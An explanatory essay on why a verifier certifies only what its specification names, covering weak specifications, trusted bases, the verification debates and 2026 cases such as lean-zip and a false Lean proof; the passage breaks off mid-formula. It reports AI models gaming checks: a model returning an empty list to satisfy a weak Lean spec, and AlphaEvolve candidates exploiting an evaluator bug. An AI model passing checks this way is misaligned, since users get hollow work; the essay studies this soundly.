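# Why a verifier certifies only the properties its specification names

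## What a verifier checks, and against what

Verification means checking a finished piece of work, called the artifact, against a specification, which is an explicit written statement of what the artifact must satisfy to pass. Programmers verify software this way, chip makers verify circuit designs, mathematicians have computers check long proofs, and AI developers test trained models before release. The generator is the person, search procedure or AI model that proposed the artifact. The verifier is the procedure that checks the artifact against the specification and accepts or rejects it. An acceptance, together with the proof, test record or score behind it, is called a certificate.

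A certificate guarantees only what the specification states and what logically follows from it. This is close to a tautology, but in ordinary speech people tend to treat "verified" as meaning "correct", and "correct" as meaning "safe". Helwer argues in *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* that software is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. If somebody wants a program in which 1 × 1 equals 2, that program is not objectively wrong.

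### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order, but writes a specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. The verifier must then accept a one-line program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. A list is in ascending order when no element is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no elements that could break this rule. *Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving a sorting program correct, gives the empty list as the first case in its definition of a sorted list.

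The programmer forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers occurring the same number of times. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, this extra clause rules out the empty list. It also rules out 1, 2, 3, which is in order but has lost a 1, and 1, 1, 1, 1, which has the right length but the wrong contents. Returning the input unchanged satisfies the new clause but fails the old one, which requires the output to be in order. Only 1, 1, 2, 3 satisfies both.

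*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to measure how much a specification leaves open. It calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some permitted input. "In ascending order" alone allows infinitely many outputs for every input, but also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input leaves only one. Of 3,910 specifications tested from two benchmark collections for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 3,323 were weak. A weak specification is not necessarily a mistake, since a route planner, for example, may be free to return any of several equally short routes.

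The forgotten clause is an old classroom example. Regehr, in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, counts it among the famous faulty specifications and also calls it silly. A language model has since exploited a similar flaw. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for a program together with a machine-checkable proof. One task, in the proof language Lean, was to sort a list and remove duplicates. This specification did have a clause about the contents: a number x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. The model's program returned the empty list. Both halves of the clause are then false for every x, which makes them equivalent, so the clause holds and Lean accepted the proof. The specification would have ruled out this program if it had required separately that x is in the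 output exactly when it is in the input, and that no number occurs twice in the output. The file contained an example of the intended result, but only as a comment, which Lean ignores.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Most specifications of programs have two parts, one about the situation before the program runs and one about the situation after. The notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for proving things about programs. In its modern form it reads

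{P} C {Q}

and means: if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) The repaired sorting specification becomes

{true} C {the output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input}

where the precondition "true" makes no demand on the input at all. Other routines do make demands. The program in *Sort* relies on a helper that inserts one number at its proper place in a list, and the helper's precondition is that the list is already in order. If another part of the program hands it a jumbled list, the output may be jumbled too, and the helper's certificate remains perfectly valid.

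The words "and C finishes" limit the guarantee to runs that end. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, while y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, with no precondition beyond the numbers being nonnegative integers, that at the end r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem still holds because it covers only runs that end. Logicians call this kind of guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program finishes. Hoare described the property he proved as necessary but not sufficient for the program to be correct. Dafny requires total correctness; Silva and colleagues note that it accepts a routine only if the routine terminates whenever the precondition holds.

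### Proofs, tests and scores

Verifiers differ in how much of an artifact's behaviour they cover. A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, even when there are infinitely many. The sorting program in *Sort* shows how a finite proof can cover them all. To sort a list, the program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof establishes that insertion keeps an ordered list in order and neither loses nor duplicates anything. The empty list is already in order, so the program correctly sorts lists of length one, therefore lists of length two, and so on for every length. A proof checker checks the steps mechanically.

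A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing every input to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers would take more than 10,000 years, because there are 2^54 possible multiplications and each takes some tens of microseconds. The circuit will perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, and nobody knows in advance which ones. He famously concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing does amount to a proof when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

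How informative a certificate is depends on both how many inputs the check covers and how much it requires of each output, so a check over more inputs is not always better. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay on vague instructions to coding models, recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general rule on each. The essay compares two tests of a sorting routine. The conventional test tries two lists and compares each result with the exact right answer. The property-based test tries as many random lists as the tool generates, but checks only that each element of the result is no larger than the next. A routine that always returns the empty list fails the conventional test but passes the property-based one. Proving the same rule for all inputs would not rule out this routine either.

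A score is a number, such as points on a benchmark, the speed of a program or the size of a mathematical construction. Accepting or rejecting a candidate on its score takes a further rule, such as a pass mark or "better than the best so far". Suppose someone scores sorting routines by counting the neighbouring elements in the wrong order in their output across a thousand random lists, and the lowest count wins. A program that always returns an empty list scores a perfect zero, while a real sorting routine with one rare bug scores slightly worse and loses. A score has the same limits as a test suite because it comes from particular inputs, and it also lets a good result on one input make up for a bad result on another. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs towards a higher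 score, with candidates scored on a finite list of test cases. It concludes that correctness in such work is inseparable from how one specifies the scoring function.

### Observation model and trusted base

Even a strong specification can constrain only what is in its observation model, the list of things about an artifact's behaviour that the specification can refer to. For the sorting routine, the list contains only the input and the output. It omits running time, memory use and power consumption, so a routine that takes a week passes as easily as one that takes a millisecond. *Sort* estimates the time and memory an insertion takes but does not prove those estimates. Dijkstra gives the example of two programs that decide whether two arrays are equal. One compares every pair of elements, while the other stops at the first difference. They always give the same answer but can take different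 numbers of steps. Dijkstra writes that programs with the same net effect are "equivalent in that sense and a priori not in ...". Silva and colleagues' A_S(x) has the same limit, because the only outputs it counts are returned values and changes to memory that the routine has permission to modify.

The trusted base is everything a certificate assumes to be correct without checking it, usually the compiler that translates the program for the machine, the hardware, and the verifier itself. Hoare made the guarantee conditional on the programming language working as the axioms describe, and thought that with a proved program, a proved compiler and proved hardware, confidence would depend only on the reliability of the electronics. Real projects prove less than that and list their remaining assumptions. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness,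 say in *What the Proofs Assume* that they assume the kernel's assembly code is correct and the hardware works as their model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. In 2009 the proof reached only as far as the kernel's C code, so anyone relying on it also had to trust the compiler and the linker. The developers have since extended it to the binary code that the machine runs. Some trusted base always remains, because a program has to check the proof and a machine has to run that program. Dijkstra advised writing the assumptions down, as in a proof about a division program that needs only exact integer arithmetic between 0 and twice the number to be divided.

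### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that an artifact meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification captures what people need. In 1984, Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces. Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, repeats an explanation originally drafted for a NASA software facility, which warns that verification will not ensure that a system is useful. The empty-list program passed verification, but it failed on validation, and that failure happened before anybody wrote code.

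A strong specification can still fail to state what the user wants. "The output is in descending order and is a rearrangement of the input" allows exactly one output per input, but it is useless to someone who wanted ascending order. A proof cannot establish that a specification matches the user's intention, because the intention is in somebody's head. One can write a more abstract specification and prove that the first one implements it, but as Helwer observes, the chain always ends in a human idea. *Sort* suggests stating the requirement in two different ways and proving the versions equivalent. It does this for "in ascending order", comparing neighbours in one version and any two positions in the other. This is a good way to catch a slip in the wording, but it would not have caught the forgotten clause, since both versions allow the empty list.

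Examples of wrong answers are better at exposing a faulty specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents 189 programming problems and tests each specification against outputs it should reject. For a routine that removes one element from an array, these include an output that is too short, one with a change before the removed element and one with a change after it, each of which violates a different clause. One such example, the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output, would have exposed the faulty sorting specification. But someone has to think of the wrong answer first. Verified systems in real use have had specifications that allowed incorrect implementations, including IronFleet, a distributed system that Silva and colleagues discuss.

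### Generate and verify

In a generate-and-verify system, a generator repeatedly proposes artifacts and a verifier checks them, keeping those that pass or score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve does this: a language model makes altered copies of the better programs in a population, an evaluator supplied by the user scores them, and the higher-scoring ones become the parents of the next round. Bursuc and colleagues' loop works on one program at a time. The model writes code and a proof, software looks for known ways of switching off the proof checker, the checker runs, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt, usually up to five in all. The generator need not be reliable. Language models are inventive and often wrong, but for many problems checking a solution is far easier than finding one, so bad proposals use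 only computing time as long as the verifier rejects them. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) makes this case for proof-writing, arguing that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense because the checker will reject any invalid proof and force a retry. That holds for proofs of a given statement, but the checker cannot determine whether the statement was worth proving. A loop that keeps whatever passes will also keep an artifact that passes for a reason nobody intended. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve users have seen candidate programs get high scores by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function handled incorrectly.

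## The argument, premise by premise

Four premises show why a certificate guarantees nothing beyond its specification. Let S be a specification, and let Q be a property that an artifact may have or lack, such as keeping a password secret.

1. S picks out a set of acceptable artifacts, namely those that satisfy every clause of S.
2. The verifier's verdict on an artifact depends only on whether the artifact belongs to that set.
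3. Acceptance guarantees Q only if every artifact in the set has Q.
4. At least one artifact in the set lacks Q.

Acceptance therefore does not guarantee Q. Premises 1 and 3 define "specification" and "guarantee", and premise 2 describes an ideal verifier, so a disagreement about a particular certificate is usually about premise 4. That premise is true if a single artifact satisfies S but lacks Q, even if nobody would ever submit it. If no such artifact exists, then S implies Q, and Q counts as a named property whether or not any clause mentions it.

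In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must factor a whole number C by producing A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program does this, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program returns 1 and C every time. The programmer adds a clause forbidding 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Also requiring positive numbers excludes both programs, but then no program can satisfy the specification for a prime such as 7, so the programmer has to restrict the input to composite numbers. Each repair changes which programs are acceptable, so somebody has to check premise 4 again.

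An acceptable artifact can also do more than S requires. Symons and Horner (2019) point out in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that verification does not rule this out. Their example is a toolkit that gives an administrator access to a machine and also gives an intruder a back door. They add that a saw and a stick of dynamite both meet the requirement to cut a piece of wood.

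Real verifiers fall short of premise 2. A proof checker rejects a correct program submitted without a proof, and a test suite accepts a program that fails only on inputs nobody tried. The argument still works if the set contains whatever the verifier would actually accept. That set is larger than intended for a test suite, which weakens the guarantee, and smaller for a prover, which occasionally guarantees a property that S doesn't mention. For example, if a prover rejects all multithreaded programs because it can't handle them, every program it accepts is single-threaded, even though S doesn't require this. But the tool's next release may remove that limitation, and the guarantee with it, so anyone who relies on the property should add it to S.

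### Guarantee and evidence

If acceptance guarantees Q, no accepted artifact lacks it. Evidence for Q only makes Q more probable than it was. Acceptance can be evidence about a property that S leaves out, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(Q | accepted) = P(accepted | Q) × P(Q) / [P(accepted | Q) × P(Q) + P(accepted | not Q) × P(not Q)]

P(Q) is the prior, the probability of Q before the verdict. The rule also uses two pass rates, one for artifacts with Q and one for artifacts without it.

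If 900 of 1,000 routines that import customer records check for malformed records, the prior probability that a routine has the checks is 0.9. The verifier runs each routine only on well-formed records and accepts it if the results are right and arrive within a time limit. If the checks take no noticeable time, routines with and without them may well pass at the same rate. At a rate of 60%, for instance, 540 routines with checks and 60 without would pass, so the probability that an accepted routine has the checks would still be 0.9.

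Now suppose the time limit is tight, so that half of the routines with checks miss it and all of the routines without checks pass. That leaves 450 with checks and 100 without, so the probability that an accepted routine has checks falls from 0.9 to 450/550, or about 0.82. The certificate is still valid, but a buyer who picks an accepted routine is more likely to get one without checks than a buyer who picks at random from the original 1,000. Selection by score can remove qualities that the specification doesn't name.

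The probability that a passing routine has Q can also rise, because programmers who forget the checks may be careless in general. If only half of their routines pass and all the routines by other programmers pass, it rises to 900/950, or about 0.95. Passing guarantees Q only if no routine without Q passes.

How strongly a pass suggests that a program does what its user wants depends on the generator as well as the verifier. People trying to sort a list almost never write a program that returns an empty one, so when a person's program passes the check "in ascending order", it very probably does sort. A search procedure that tries the shortest programs first will reach the empty-list program early, so a pass is hardly any evidence of sorting. In both cases, the verifier guarantees only that the output is in ascending order. Someone who has found that verified code is usually good has learned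 something about the people who wrote it, and this experience may be a poor guide to code from a different generator.

### What people infer from "verified"

People draw stronger conclusions from the word "verified" than the argument allows, and sometimes they act on them. The argument is therefore worth stating, despite the objection that it is trivial. Its conclusion does follow from a definition of "guarantee" that few people would reject, and specialists in verification hardly need to be told it.

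De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is provably correct, but not "to what extent it is reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". They fear that programmers who trust verification will remove the safeguards they had built in. They point to Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, whose designers had made no special provision for handling exceptions because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs." But a verified program can encounter a hardware fault, or an input that violates its precondition.

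*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) starts from the fact that AI agents write code faster than humans can review it. In Philipp's system, the agents write and verify security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypted connections, and the prover is "the judge of whether the code is correct". That is reasonable for the properties the specification names. But a prover would not flag a routine that writes an encryption key to a log file if no clause forbids it, whereas a human reviewer might notice it. Replacing the reviewer with a prover may therefore remove the only check on properties the specification leaves out.

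*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, describes advocates who go further and expect proofs that in effect guarantee a zero failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Smith blamed the vocabulary for such hopes. He called it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to speak of correctness, since a proof shows only that the program and the specification, both formal descriptions, are compatible. He proposed the term "relative consistency" instead.

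### What a strong specification implies

Defenders of verification can fairly reply that a good specification implies many properties that none of its clauses mention. The best example is the seL4 kernel, whose 2009 proof of functional correctness shows that the kernel's C code does only what its abstract specification allows.

This rules out whole classes of bug. In a buffer overflow, for instance, code writes past the end of an area of memory and corrupts whatever lies next to it. The specification defines how each request to the kernel may change the kernel's state, and it does not permit corrupting a neighbouring object. If an overflow could occur, the kernel would violate the specification and the proof would fail. Similar reasoning excludes null-pointer errors, crashes and endless loops in the kernel's code. Premise 4 is false for the absence of these bugs, so the certificate guarantees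 their absence.

The 2009 proof did not show whether the kernel keeps the programs running on it apart. In 2011 the developers proved integrity, meaning that a program can change data only where its access rights allow. In 2013 they proved confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn data it has no right to read. Integrity followed from the existing specification once the developers stated how the access rights had to be set up. In that sense the specification had named it all along, but nobody could rely on it until someone derived it. Confidentiality required changing the kernel first, because an implementation can refine its specification faithfully and still leak secrets, and the version verified in 2009 did not yet enforce the property the developers wanted.

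The security proofs assume that the assembly code and hardware are correct. They also assume that the code that starts the kernel leaves it in a proper initial state, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or under trusted control. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel information can flow through. The developers acknowledge that this last assumption is false because the model omits timing, so their theorem covers only the channels in the model.

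### Complete relative to what?

A specification can be complete only relative to an observation model, so even a more complete specification than seL4's can leave something out. If two artifacts differ only in ways that the observation model does not cover, no specification written in terms of that model, not even the strongest possible, can accept one and reject the other. If one of the two artifacts has Q and the other lacks it, premise 4 holds again.

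The natural response is to enlarge the model, and Smith shows how difficult this is by trying to write a purchase contract for a refrigerator. It should keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might qualify, so the contract needs a clause about structure. It also needs clauses about weight and noise, and one to stop the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when the door opens. The contract must also cover how people use the refrigerator, since a customer may put a running toaster inside, unplug it or spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute, and then complain that it is no longer between 3 and 6 degrees. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, which a formal verifier can't do because it has only the clauses.

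Enlarging the model as far as possible defeats the purpose of enlarging it. A model fine enough to tell any two artifacts apart would allow a specification that accepts exactly one artifact, but somebody would first have to write down every physical detail of that artifact. The verifier would then only compare the artifact with its description, and it would be as hard as before to determine whether the thing described has Q. Smith points out that models are useful because they leave things out, whereas a machine acts in a world that includes what the model omits. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have caught this error, because the designers' model did not include the moon.

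### The dispute over program verification

Critics and defenders of verification worked out most of this argument between 1979 and 1990, and often accused each other of missing the point. The field was already decades old. McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) traces it to Turing and von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct by a method that Floyd generalized in 1967.

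De Millo and colleagues predicted that verification was "bound to fail", mainly for a social reason. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, and nobody would do that with thousands of lines of mechanical deduction. This argument concerns whether to trust the verifier and has no bearing on what a trustworthy verdict would cover, but they also raised a logical objection that does. Requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. They added that real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of compilers and operating systems filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete.

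The journal printed letters in reply that November, under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport compared a program with no demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture, which should be published only if it is exceptionally interesting. Another defender rejected the complaint that the programmer would not know the limits within which a verified program works, since the precondition states them. But this writer conceded, about the informal step, that "we have no way of proving what users want." The writer said bugs in verified programs would be like the slowdown when union members obey every rule slavishly; for example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

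Richard Hill, who sided with the critics, thought that such errors were also the expensive ones. He cited a survey in which data-processing departments spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 60% went on enhancements for users, better documentation and faster code. Within six months of the original paper, a critic and a defender agreed that no proof could find an error in the specification, though they disagreed about how much the rest of the work was worth.

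The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the quarrel with a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He held that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". This objection concerns the trusted base, and it would apply even to a perfect specification. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The ten signatories denied that their field aimed at absolute guarantees about programs on real hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had stated that aim in print, and he later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

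Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about programs are theorems about a model, and as in any applied mathematics, they carry over to a physical computer only as far as the model fits. The fit is usually good for computers but much worse for their users and surroundings, and a proof that a program carries out an algorithm is of little use if the job needed a different algorithm. Barwise had quoted Hoare's claim that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had dropped Hoare's qualification "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

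The dispute later cooled, and the two sides moved closer together. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", a remark that the blogger egdaylight discusses alongside Smith's paper. But the 1979 paper still annoyed people. Lipton (2019) reports that when Harry Lewis was editing an anthology of classic papers, a colleague wanted it left out as a polemical overreach.

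In August 2026 Ivan Gavran reassessed the 1979 arguments given the arrival of AI coding agents. According to Aktagon Signals' summary, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), the claim that fully automatic verification is out of reach is less credible now than it was in 1979. Igor Konnov, for example, used AI assistance to work on a Lean proof that the Ben-Or protocol is safe. The step from informal requirement to formal specification remains unverified, although newer specification languages such as Quint let people explore edge cases interactively.

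The summary dismisses two of the old worries too quickly. It rejects the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would weaken other defences because this assumes the worst of engineers, but Euclid's designers did leave out exception handling because they expected programs to be verified. It also plays down the 1979 paper's demand that people derive the program and the specification independently, on the ground that humans can decide which to change when the two conflict. But if one AI model drafts both from the same misreading of a request, the two will agree and the proof will succeed.

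## Where a proof stops: weak specifications, unverified code and trusted components

A "verified" program can still fail its users in four ways. The specification may require too little. It may be good but cover only part of the program, with a bug in the rest. A component in the trusted base, such as the compiler or the runtime, may be faulty. Or the verifier may accept a proof of a false statement. Researchers documented all four in 2026, when AI models were writing verified programs in bulk and searching them for bugs.

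### Programs without a postcondition

Dafny can accept a program with no postcondition. The certificate then guarantees that the program terminates but guarantees nothing about its results. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue that a single "percentage verified" hides this, and they report three measurements, which they call surfaces. Surface A is whether the verifier accepts the program. Surface B is whether the program is linked to the specification, which requires at least one of its postconditions to mention a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. Surface C is whether the specification captures what the user asked for.

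Their example is a program that should return the maximum of a list. In one version, the specification file defines the maximum correctly, under the name MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition that mentions it. The verifier therefore never compares the program with the definition, and the program passes surface A but fails surface B. In another version, the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes A and B but fails C.

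To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard collection. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition linked to the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other collections of Python problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the attempts, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a linked postcondition.

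The prompt probably explains much of the gap. Its worked example shows a method with no postcondition, followed by expected results for a few sample inputs. Dafny assumes these expectations hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs. The model reproduced this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the method, for the misleading figure, but they did not run a controlled comparison to separate the prompt's effect from the model's. They also warn that a missing link does not prove a certificate empty. A program with a meaningful requirement written directly into its postcondition, such as "the result is twice the input", will fail surface B, while one with a linked predicate that is true of every output will pass. The programs mostly worked, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but nearly all the evidence for that came from the tests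 rather than the certificates.

VCG, a stricter system built by Vempaty and colleagues, rejects any component that lacks a link to its specification. It does better, but on one collection of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) still failed tests withheld from the system, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. These failures could have come from specifications that mention the right predicate but constrain it too little, or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects a program to its tests, or in the tests. The totals do not show how much each cause contributed.

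Even the programs that passed their tests often had poor specifications. The researchers took the 1,316 verified programs in the second collection that passed, turned each postcondition into a small program, and ran it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Only 535 of the 1,316 passed this check and the benchmark's other checks, one of which examines the precondition.

People write faulty specifications too. CLEVER is a collection of 161 Lean problems, each with a human-written reference specification. A model must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, and then write a program and prove that correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI systems work through the collection and found arguably erroneous references in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's authors reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. Proving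 a specification equivalent to an erroneous reference shows only that it has the same error. It may not show even that, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent, however else they differ. The AI systems' own specifications came out better than the human ones, with the strongest system's judged arguably valid for 98.8% of the entries. The systems made that judgement themselves, and Sosso and colleagues then inspected it.

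### A false step that Lean can prove

Mathematicians run the same risk when software translates an argument from ordinary language into a proof language. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of such translation programs. The input was a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. A translation model called Kimina turned the step into a Lean theorem but declared x to be a natural number.

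No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The theorem's assumption is never true, so any conclusion follows from it. Lean would accept a proof that 3^(x+2) is 51, or equally that it is 45 or 1,000. In the original step, x is roughly 1.46, and the conclusion is false. The translation replaced this false claim with one that is easy to prove, and the proof of the new claim is valid.

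The testers knew where to look because they had planted this error, but someone who hands over a long argument for translation doesn't have that advantage. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the FaithformBench team found silent changes of this kind in every specialised translation model it tested, and the problem was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

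### A verified compression library

The bugs in lean-zip came from outside its specification. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems holds for any data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem alone does not guarantee that compression makes anything smaller, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send other data. Other proofs in the project cover the compression format and the checksums.

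*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes setting a Claude agent to break the library. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified, and removed an optional connection to the original C library. The agent then fuzzed the remaining code, running it on huge numbers of altered files to try to make it crash. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

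It did crash the archive parser, the module that opens a ZIP file and locates the compressed data inside. No theorems covered this module. A ZIP file includes a field for the size of its contents, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without first comparing the number with the real size of the file, a check that the ordinary unzip tool performs. A 156-byte file with a value of several exabytes in that field used up the memory and stopped the program.

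The agent also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for jobs such as allocating memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer keeps this sum in 64 bits, so it wraps around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then reads far more than that into them. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this bug, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote. A five-line Lean program unrelated to compression could trigger it.

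In lean-zip, a crafted file reached the faulty runtime code through a size field that the parser did not check. A proof that the parser never requests more data than the file contains would therefore have protected lean-zip from both bugs. But the runtime is a trusted component that other Lean programs also depend on, and it would have remained just as dangerous to them until it was repaired.

The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is consistent with an older result cited on kirancodes.me. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, they found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes.

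### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed that Lean could display a false proof as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the bug, which was in a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean can establish what such a function returns either by reasoning from its logical definition or by compiling and running it. The two methods gave different results for a request for a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, far past the end of the string. By the definition the result is the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string.

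One could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits chose to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had announced a real formal proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long.

The company says this was not a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. The trick needed native_decide, a command that runs compiled code and records the answer as an extra axiom, so anyone relying on the proof must also trust the compiler. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the extra axiom, but the blue check marks in the editor did not show it. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

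The theorem about 3^x = 5 relies on the same rule of logic, but a careful reader can find the fault in its statement. The statement of Fermat's theorem was correct, so checking the specification more carefully would not have helped. The practical defence is to reject proofs that depend on unexpected axioms. To guard against errors in the kernel itself, Trail of Bits want more work on separately written alternative kernels, so that a mistake in one program does not decide whether a proof is accepted.

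### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Verified software can have several of these faults at once, and its developers and critics may then disagree about what "verified" covered. Cryspen develops cryptographic libraries, some of them partly verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of them, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, in the mechanism that protects its keys against quantum computers. Another lets a message counter overflow and restart from zero, so the library reuses a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. With one common cipher, this reveals a secret that lets an attacker forge messages.

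Kobeissi's firm published the first of these findings on February 5, 2026. A week later Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company had always explained to users what it verified and against which specifications. Cryspen had verified only part of libcrux, its guarantees covered only the verified modules, and the library was still a pre-release. Users also had to trust the Rust compiler, the translation tool and the prover, and Cryspen offered no proof that the compiled code resists timing attacks.

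Bhargavan added that bugs in verified libraries are usually found in the unverified parts. HACL*, an older library, consists of C and assembly code generated from 245,000 lines of verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in its specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unverified part. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far, and invited readers to report any that verification should have caught.

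Kobeissi's firm took up the invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors, all in the part of libcrux that implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that quantum computers should not be able to break. ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them and expands them on arrival. To expand a number y that was compressed to d bits, the program multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, which gives

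(3,329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

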